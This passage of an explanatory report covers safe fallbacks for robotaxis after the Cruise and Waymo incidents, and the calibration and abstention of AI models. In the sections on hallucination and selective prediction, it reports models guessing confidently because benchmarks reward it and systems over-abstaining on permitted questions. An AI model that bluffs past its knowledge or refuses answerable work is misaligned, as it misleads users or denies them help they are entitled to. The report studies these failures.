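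Delays on real streets can be worse than in this queue, because a waiting car can trap others. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

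According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge also slowed the hotline for emergency services. The people best placed to report a blocked street could not get through quickly when they most needed to. Mathematical models of an agent that asks a mentor for help usually assume that the answer arrives before the agent's next action. That was roughly true of Waymo's system at noon but not at 6 pm.

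### Repairs and new rules

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The second change addresses the cause, because one answer replaces hundreds of separate questions. In the hypothetical queue, halving the number of requests this way would be enough. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator's rulemaking needed to address.

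Traffic jammed again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor attributed much of the disruption to Waymo cars and cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety workers had not worked as designed. A map of blackouts does not help with a crowd, which is the weakness of repairing a fallback one event at a time.

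The state had already adopted new rules for driverless cars in April. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars out of a declared emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The 53-minute call would break the first rule. The second is harder to satisfy through good communication alone, because a boxed-in car cannot leave.

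A state law will also allow fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A car could hold up an ambulance for 25 minutes without reaching that threshold, and the patient might die during the delay.

The utilities regulator has been slower to take up the fallback itself. Before its staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026, they asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in a protest against the expansion. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff ruled the protest out of scope and left safe operation on the road to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision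 in the regulator's wider rulemaking, deals with matters such as permits and airports and leaves the proceeding open.

The DMV did make a formal finding against Waymo in November 2026, but over a different failure. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones.

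### Conditions for a safe fallback

The Cruise car's fallback suited the situation its software had inferred, but not the one it was in. A safe fallback has to suit the actual state. The difficulty is that agents fall back when they are unsure what the actual state is, so the fallback must be tolerable in every state that the agent cannot rule out. Let C be the set of those states, and H the limit on harm from a single failure. Fallback b then passes if

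L(s, b) ≤ H for every s in C.

Some invented harm scores for a car that has just hit something, with H = 25, show how the test works:

| Actual state | Pull over | Stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Light side impact, nobody near | 0 | 2 |
| Person under the car | 100 | 5 |

Staying put passes in both states. Pulling over passes only if the car can rule out a person underneath. An agent that minimises expected harm would reach much the same answer. If p is the probability that someone is under the car, the expected harm is 100p for pulling over and 2 + 3p for staying put, so pulling over is better only when p is below about 2 per cent. Software that is certain of a side impact sets p to zero and therefore pulls over.

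The agent therefore must not determine C using the perception that has just failed. Cruise's software had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, and the car had then hit an unidentified object in its lane, so the software should have kept "person under the car" in C until separate evidence ruled it out. Koopman similarly concludes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath.

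The car had one safeguard that met this condition. Its degraded mode responded to a slipping wheel and worked without the software recognising a person. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

A fallback can also wrongly rely on things other than perception. Waymo's cars could generally recognise a dark traffic signal, but their fallback needed an available remote worker and a working network. Smith points out that if the outage had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help. Some of Waymo's own facilities also lost power that afternoon. Designers should check whether the event that triggers a fallback could also take away anything the fallback needs.

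Finally, the fallback must still work when many agents use it at once, so the harm done by the whole fleet needs a separate limit. In traffic, harm can grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because drivers can steer around one stopped car but several can close a junction. Tests of a single car will not reveal this. SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road.

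### Does doing nothing pass?

Doing nothing may not meet all these conditions, and the phrase is ambiguous. For a moving car, it could mean that the software sends no new commands, in which case the car may keep rolling, or that the car stops, which requires braking, possibly with a lorry close behind. In a Markov decision process, doing nothing is another action with its own probabilities of leading to other states, some of them bad.

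The main advantage of freezing is that it requires hardly any perception. It would have worked well in the Cruise case, where the emergency workers who reached the scene asked for the car to stay where it was while they freed the woman. But whether freezing is suitable depends too much on the system's actual state for a general rule. A robot holding a mop can safely freeze, but one that has just turned on a tap can't, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a set of files may leave them worse off than if it had never started. Freezing also works badly when many agents share a space, as the blackout showed.

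Whether it is safe for the agent to do nothing also depends on how long it waits. Koopman's brief wait after a collision barely delays other drivers, whereas Waymo's cars had to wait until someone answered their requests for confirmation. A designer could set a time limit, after which a car at a dark signal would treat it as a four-way stop without confirmation. But the car would then be relying on the same software that was too uncertain to proceed without asking. That risk may be acceptable at a dark signal, since Waymo's cars had crossed thousands of them, but not when someone might be under the wheels, so the time limit has to depend on what the agent is unsure about.

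Sometimes no available action is safe. A car stopped on a railway crossing with someone possibly underneath can only choose the less harmful of staying and moving. To avoid such situations, a system should act earlier, while it still has a safe option. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 ahead of storms, after its cars had caused traffic backups in the previous week's flooding. Parking a fleet while the streets are dry is easy and does not depend on how well the cars recognise deep water. But it leaves people without transport, perhaps when they need it most. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars away from major events could work in the short term but not permanently, because a city still has to get emergency room staff to the hospital.

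## Calibrated uncertainty, and how it holds up on unfamiliar inputs

With the invented harm scores for the Cruise crash, pulling over was the better choice only if the chance of a person under the car was below about 2 per cent. Applying that rule well requires an accurate probability. If the software puts the chance at 1 per cent in situations where it is really 10 per cent, the car will pull over when it should stay put.

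### Comparing confidence with results

A system is calibrated if, among the cases where its stated confidence is p, it is right in a fraction p of them:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. One mistake at 90 per cent confidence proves little, but a system that gets only 60 of 100 answers given at that confidence right is overconfident.

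To check calibration, researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence. For each band they plot the share of right answers against the average confidence, which gives a reliability diagram. The points of a calibrated system lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bands counting for more:

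ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in band b, acc_b is the share of answers in that band that are right, and conf_b is the average confidence of answers in that band.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a language model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, forecast its own success at research mathematics. The model picked 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only ones it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already settled or badly formulated. The model then tried to prove or disprove the other 87.

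| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled | Share settled | Gap | Conjectures × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

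The last column adds up to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Leaving out conjectures with forecasts below 50 per cent does not explain the gap, because a calibrated model's 60 per cent forecasts come true 60 per cent of the time whether or not the lower ones are included.

ECE depends on where the confidence bands begin and end. Suppose a model assigns 0.62 confidence to its answers on 100 questions and gets 52 right, then assigns 0.68 on another 100 and gets 78 right. In a single band from 0.6 to 0.7, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the error is zero. Splitting the band at 0.65 raises the error to 0.10.

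Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a forecaster can also get a perfect ECE without knowing much. A forecaster who had given all 87 conjectures a probability of 0.103, the overall success rate, would have had no calibration error, even without knowing which conjectures were promising.

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

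Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of being right is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by stating their actual belief. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The absolute difference |p − y| is not proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.

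ChatGPT's Brier score on the conjectures was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating a probability of 0.5 every time, or the score of about 0.093 from stating 0.103 every time. The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a poor score alone does not show which one is the problem.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A badly calibrated system can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model that always states 0.9 confidence when right and 0.8 when wrong. The model is miscalibrated, since every answer it gives at 0.8 is wrong, but anyone who knows the pattern can pick out every mistake.

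The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for the model in the example and 0.5 for a forecaster who always states the same number. ChatGPT's forecasts reached 0.714, a rough figure because it settled only nine conjectures. The 17 conjectures with a forecast of at least 0.75 included four of those nine, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17.

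An agent can use either property to decide when to fall back. If its confidence is calibrated and it acts only when that confidence is above 1 − ε, at most a fraction ε of its actions will be wrong. If its confidence only separates right answers from wrong ones, someone has to find the cut-off from examples with known answers. In the 0.9 and 0.8 case, a cut-off of 0.85 works perfectly, but it may not work in a new building.

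### Ignorance and chance

A probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. With aleatoric uncertainty, more study does not help. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and studying the coin will not improve the forecast. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nothing indicates which, the forecast should also be 0.5, but a single toss shows which it is.

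Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads, which the forecaster may not know. The variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

Var(outcome) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. The fair coin has an aleatoric part of 0.25 and an epistemic part of 0, and the trick coin has the reverse. A forecast of 0.5 is calibrated for both, so we can't tell from calibration alone whether more information would help.

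The cleaning robot from the factory faces both kinds of uncertainty. Solvent removes a stain nine times in ten, and even a robot that knows this figure cannot tell whether the next stain will come out. The robot may also not know whether the carpet can withstand solvent, but someone in the office could tell it, so asking for help is useful for this second kind of uncertainty but rarely for the first.

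The boundary depends on what information counts as available. One benchmark question asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The colour isn't random, but a model that cannot consult anyone who was there may as well treat it as random.

### Where the numbers come from

The cheapest source of confidence is the network's own output. A classifier computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

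pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities serves as the confidence. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed answers, even when the right answer is not listed.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrected this well on familiar data. This method divides every logit by a single parameter, T, before the softmax. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples held back from training. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top answer gets a probability of 0.84 when T = 1 and 0.63 when T = 2. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

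An ensemble can also give some idea of epistemic uncertainty. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a typical one, made up of five image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different random starting settings. The average of their predictions is the forecast, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the answer remains given the training data. Unlike five copies of one policy, separately trained networks can give different answers about carpet, but they can also all learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. In the CoinRun game, using an ensemble to decide when to ask for help did no better than asking at random.

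Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a robot has to identify floor types and its developers accept an error rate α of 10 per cent. They take n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. For each, they compute a score, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label, so that a high score marks a surprising example. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th. For a new floor, the robot lists every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. This set C satisfies

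P(true label ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier produces long lists.

However, the guarantee holds only on average across floors. Suppose that 90 per cent of the floors in the labelled examples are concrete and 10 per cent are carpet, and that the robot's list always includes the right answer for concrete but never for carpet. Coverage is 90 per cent, as guaranteed. When the robot moves to an office where half the floors are carpet, the new floors are no longer exchangeable with the old examples, and coverage falls to 50 per cent. The lists look the same, so the robot has no sign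 that the guarantee no longer holds.

### What happened when the images changed

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift in 2019, before today's heavily pretrained models. They trained image classifiers on two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. With every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, because confidence did not fall in step with accuracy.

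A quarter of the distorted test sets had an expected calibration error (ECE) at or above the upper-quartile figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped a good deal with mild distortion and much less with severe distortion, as one would expect with T fitted to clean photographs. On a model that predicted ad clicks, it made the Brier score under shift slightly worse. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy distortion.

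When researchers showed a classifier of handwritten digits pictures of other things, most methods still gave highly confident predictions. Natural inputs were enough to cause this, and an attacker can design inputs that raise confidence further.

Later work has confirmed much of this. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with slightly smaller networks and closely reproduced the 2019 results for plain networks and ensembles. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pretrained on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left one model's ECE almost unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Using a Gaussian process as the output layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

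*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image-model architectures with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The recent models were underconfident on familiar photographs. As distortion increased, their calibration error fell, while the older models' error rose.

Part of this improvement comes from two errors that cancel. Suppose a model is right about 86 per cent of clean photographs but its average confidence is 77 per cent. Blur cuts both to 70 per cent. The calibration error falls to zero because accuracy dropped by 16 points and confidence by only 7. If the developers had first corrected the underconfidence, the model's confidence on the blurred photographs would be about 79 per cent, which is too high. Hekler and colleagues saw the same pattern in EVA, a real model, where temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the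 highest level of distortion.

The cancelling does not account for everything, since confidence also drifted less in the recent models than in the older ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, also found a benefit from pretraining. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or tissue stain. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. After a further test, they attributed this to pretraining rather than size, which fits the 2019 result that bigger networks alone did not help.

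Roschewitz and colleagues also found an easy improvement for single models, which was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the examples used for recalibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well, even for medical scans, but it often worsened calibration on familiar data. Adding textures tended to make calibration worse for ensembles. The best results came from recalibrating each pretrained model in the ordinary way and then averaging their predictions.

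A developer can therefore do much better than in 2019, but must still guess how far conditions will change in order to choose among these methods. A correction that is right for the factory may be harmful in the office, and the developer usually has labelled examples only from the factory.

### Why chat models lose calibration

A language model is first trained to predict text, which produces a base model, and then trained further to be useful as an assistant. The first stage favours calibration. Its objective, the negative log-likelihood, is a proper score like Brier's, so a base model does best by giving each continuation its true probability. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that base models were well calibrated on questions with a fixed set of answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends this finding to open-ended questions, grouping answers by meaning rather than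 wording, but reports that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks this calibration.

Plaut and colleagues measured how well calibrated chat models remain after tuning. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Most models assigned probabilities above 0.95 to answers that were right only about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models were not better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07), though 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Llama 3.1 was much better calibrated than Llama 3.0 at similar accuracy, so the details of tuning probably matter.

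The same probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more capable models. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.81. Falcon 7B, which got 29 per cent of the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.525, hardly better than chance. GPT-4o got 87 per cent right and had an AUROC of 0.842. Plaut concludes that the later training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

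This information has practical value. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose a cut-off below which a model would decline to answer. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −2 for a wrong one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 points per 100 questions to 27.9, while that of GPT-4o, which had fewer mistakes to avoid, rose only from 59.9 to 61.4. The 20 questions came from the same datasets as the test, which made choosing a cut-off much easier than it would be for questions of an unknown kind. The study left out reasoning models because their makers did not release the probabilities.

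### Guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a well-calibrated base model produces false statements. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. A calibrated model could assign equal probability to each of 365 dates, but any date it then printed would almost certainly be wrong.

Their proof compares writing text with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. One can turn any base model into a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Let err be the rate at which the model generates errors and err_iiv the rate at which this judge is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Then

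err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the judge errs on 10 per cent of statements and δ is 0.01, the model generates errors at least 18 per cent of the time. A related bound says that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

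A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance and 70 on average if it guesses, so developers who select for the higher score will choose a model that guesses. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores only 70 − 30 = 40 on average, while admitting ignorance still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, and doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would be enough.

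*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models decline to answer when they should, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user asks for a dog's dose and gives the prescription in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, and sometimes supplied the missing fact themselves.

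The result for reasoning rests on two models, and all 20 models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the pattern fits the argument about incentives, since reasoning training usually rewards final answers that a program can check. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. The weakness may therefore come more from what training rewards than from limits on what the models can detect.

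### Confidence in words

Most people who use a commercial model can see only its text, so they have to ask it for a probability. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the answer is just more generated text, which reflects how people express confidence rather than how often the model is right. This seems too strong as a general claim, because some models now give quite useful answers.

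*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including the one about the kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, had the worst at 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected result of picking an answer at random and stating 25 per cent confidence. More reasoning did not hurt GPT-5's score here, which was 0.141 at the low setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones.

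One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer did this despite getting only 70.5 per cent of the questions right, against 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored about 0.208 and Gemini about 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was better than this baseline by 0.103 and Gemini's by 0.040, so the volunteer was apparently much better at telling which answers were doubtful. One person is a very small sample, and newer models have come out since.

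Models can be trained to state their confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model learned to give a confidence level with its answers. After training, it gave low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Measurements inside the model suggested that it already had information about its uncertainty, and that training connected this information to the confidence it stated. This agrees with Plaut's view that tuning distorts the information but does not erase it.

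Good results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to unfamiliar work. Khaitan and colleagues tested a later model than any in ConfidenceBench on open conjectures, and its forecasts of its own success were far too high in every band. The two results do not conflict, because forecasting success before starting is harder than judging a finished answer. But an agent often needs such a forecast when it decides whether to begin a job or ask for help. The model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof. Its most confident forecast, 90 per cent, was for a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities and then could not prove.

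## How uncertainty should change what an agent does

Calibration doesn't make an agent safer if the agent ignores its own doubts. The usual argument that calibration leads to safer decisions assumes that the agent knows how likely it is to be wrong, and what a right action, a wrong action and a fallback are each worth. It also assumes that the agent has a fallback that is better than acting when it is in doubt, and that it picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If all these assumptions hold, no other way of choosing does better on average with the same information. The Cruise crash showed how the assumption about fallbacks can fail. The others can fail too, even in an agent that is calibrated overall.

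### When to act and when to ask

The standard rule for abstaining comes from Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule in a general form. For an input x, let r(x) be the expected loss from the best answer the system could give, and c the loss from abstaining. The system should abstain if r(x) > c and answer if r(x) < c.

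Suppose a right action by the cleaning robot is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −20, and asking a person to take over is worth −0.5. If the robot's chance of being right is p, acting is worth p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20 on average. This is greater than −0.5 only if p is above 19.5/21, or about 0.929. In Chow's terms, a wrong action is 21 worse than a right one and asking is 1.5 worse, so the robot should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 1.5/21, or one in 14.

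The threshold depends on what happens after the robot asks. If the person's answer let the robot finish the job and earn the 1 point, asking would be worth 0.5, and the robot should act without asking only if its confidence is above 0.976.

If the robot reports 0.97 confidence, it expects to gain 0.37 by acting, so it acts. But if it is right only 85 per cent of the time, acting loses 2.15 on average, while a robot that ignored its confidence and always asked would lose only 0.5. Underconfidence does less harm here. A robot that is right 97 per cent of the time but reports 0.90 will ask, losing 0.5 when it could have gained 0.37 on average by acting.

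*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, not its exact probability. If the threshold is between 0.91 and 0.95, a robot that confuses 0.95 with 0.99 still makes the right choice, but one that confuses 0.91 with 0.95 does not.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases with the same confidence

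Suppose a robot outputs a confidence of 0.95 in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950. It is perfectly calibrated on these cases, but they are a mixture.

| Cases | Number | Share right | Value of acting, per case | Value of acting, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 711 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 0.59 | −7.61 | −761 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −50 |

Since 0.95 is above the threshold, the robot acts every time and loses 50 points in total. Given that it cannot tell the cases apart, this is the right choice, because asking every time would lose 500. But a robot that acted in the familiar cases and asked in the unfamiliar ones would gain 711 − 50 = 661 points.

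The argument for calibration therefore needs a stronger first premise, that the robot's stated confidence matches its accuracy on unfamiliar cases as well as overall. Otherwise the overall match disappears when the proportion of unfamiliar cases changes. In a building where half the cases are unfamiliar, the robot would still state 0.95 confidence, but it would be right 79 per cent of the time and lose an average of 3.41 points per case.

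*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A robot could use this idea by requiring more than 0.95 confidence on carpet and less on concrete. But it would have to recognise carpet, and someone would need examples from carpet to choose the threshold.

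### Coverage, and an agent that always abstains

An agent that never acts makes no errors, so an error count alone would rank it as the safest agent of all. To avoid this, researchers on selective prediction, in which a system may decline some cases, report two quantities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define them using a selection function g(x), which is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. With ℓ for the loss on a case,

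coverage = E[g(x)] and selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss in those cases. If each error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate among the answers. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

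In the 1,000 cases above, a robot whose confidence separated familiar cases from unfamiliar ones would have an error rate of 1 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and 5 per cent at full coverage. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be flat at 5 per cent, and abstaining more often would not make its remaining actions safer.

The curve also helps designers who cannot quantify the burden of asking for help. They can set a maximum error rate and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk. A company that knows how many requests its staff can answer might prefer to fix coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which the agent ranks cases by expected loss and acts on those below a cut-off. For this purpose, the agent's confidence only has to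 rank the cases correctly.

An agent that always abstains has zero coverage, so its selective risk (zero divided by zero) is undefined. In the worked example, this agent would lose 500 points, while the robot that asks selectively gains 661.

A test can miss over-cautious abstention if it includes only questions that an agent should decline to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions for which abstaining is the only correct response, so a system that always abstained would get full marks. The paper also tested answerable questions, and on these the rate of over-cautious abstention was 10 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

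*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a single score for the whole curve. At each cut-off, it counts the wrong answers the system would give as a share of all cases, including those it declines. Averaging over all levels of coverage gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the system's accuracy if it has to answer everything, AUROC measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and lower scores are better. For a system with 95 per cent accuracy, the score is 0.00125 if the separation is perfect and 0.025 if the confidence is random. A system that reports zero confidence in every case also scores 0.025, because it has not distinguished any case from any other.

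A benchmark's scoring can also discourage both guessing and excessive caution. Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence threshold, t, below which it should abstain. The benchmark can then give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that always abstains scores zero, which is less than a model scores if it answers a few questions correctly and abstains on the rest.

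The same check works for agents that act over many steps. For the CoinRun game, Plaut reports the average score and how often the agent asked for help. Once an agent asks, a mentor plays the rest of the level. An agent that always asked would therefore get the mentor's high score without doing anything itself, and readers could tell only from the number of help requests. One of the two best methods asked when the probability of the agent's preferred move fell below a cut-off. The other asked at random moments, so it was more likely to ask the longer a level lasted. Asking at random worked because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, but it would be a poor safeguard for a robot holding solvent.

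### Possibilities and costs the agent has missed

An agent cannot assign a sensible probability to something it has never considered. This limitation affects a strategy that El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed, in which the agent starts with a list of hypotheses, keeps those that fit its training data, and answers only when all the remaining ones agree. The agent never makes an error if the true hypothesis is on the original list. If that list is also finite, the share of cases the agent declines shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of training examples m grows.

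With this strategy, the coffee-making robot would ask about the vase if its candidate reward functions disagreed about it. But if none of them included vases, they would all agree and the robot would knock the vase over. Adding more candidates can make an agent too cautious. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with infinitely many hypotheses, an agent that must never err has to decline every case under some distributions, even when each hypothesis simply separates two classes with a straight line.

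A compromise is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose the cleaning robot is 99 per cent confident if one of its listed hypotheses is true, and would be wrong otherwise. If it reserves 7 per cent for unlisted possibilities, its overall confidence is 0.93 × 0.99 = 0.921, and it should ask. If it reserves 6 per cent, its confidence is 0.931, and it should act. The choice therefore depends on the reserved probability, which is very hard to estimate from the training data.

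Franc and colleagues note that the cost of abstaining may also be hard to state when it has different units from the cost of an error, such as minutes of staff time against injuries. In the worked example, raising the error cost from 10 to 100 would raise the threshold from 0.864 to 0.985.

An agent that maximises expected value needs to know only the average loss from an error, but rare disasters can make up much of that average. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and a loss of 1,010 in the other. The average is 20, as before, but a small sample of past errors could easily include only losses of 10, and a threshold based on that sample would be too low.

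Expected value is especially hard to use when the possible harm is enormous and its probability is tiny. If an action worth 1 point has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10 million points of harm, its expected value is about −9. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected value is about 0.9. Observing outcomes will rarely settle which figure is right, since it takes about three million trials without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below one in a million. An agent that accepted every claim of a tiny chance of enormous harm would also be easy to paralyse, because anyone can make up a larger harm. Asking or waiting may also carry a tiny chance of disaster.

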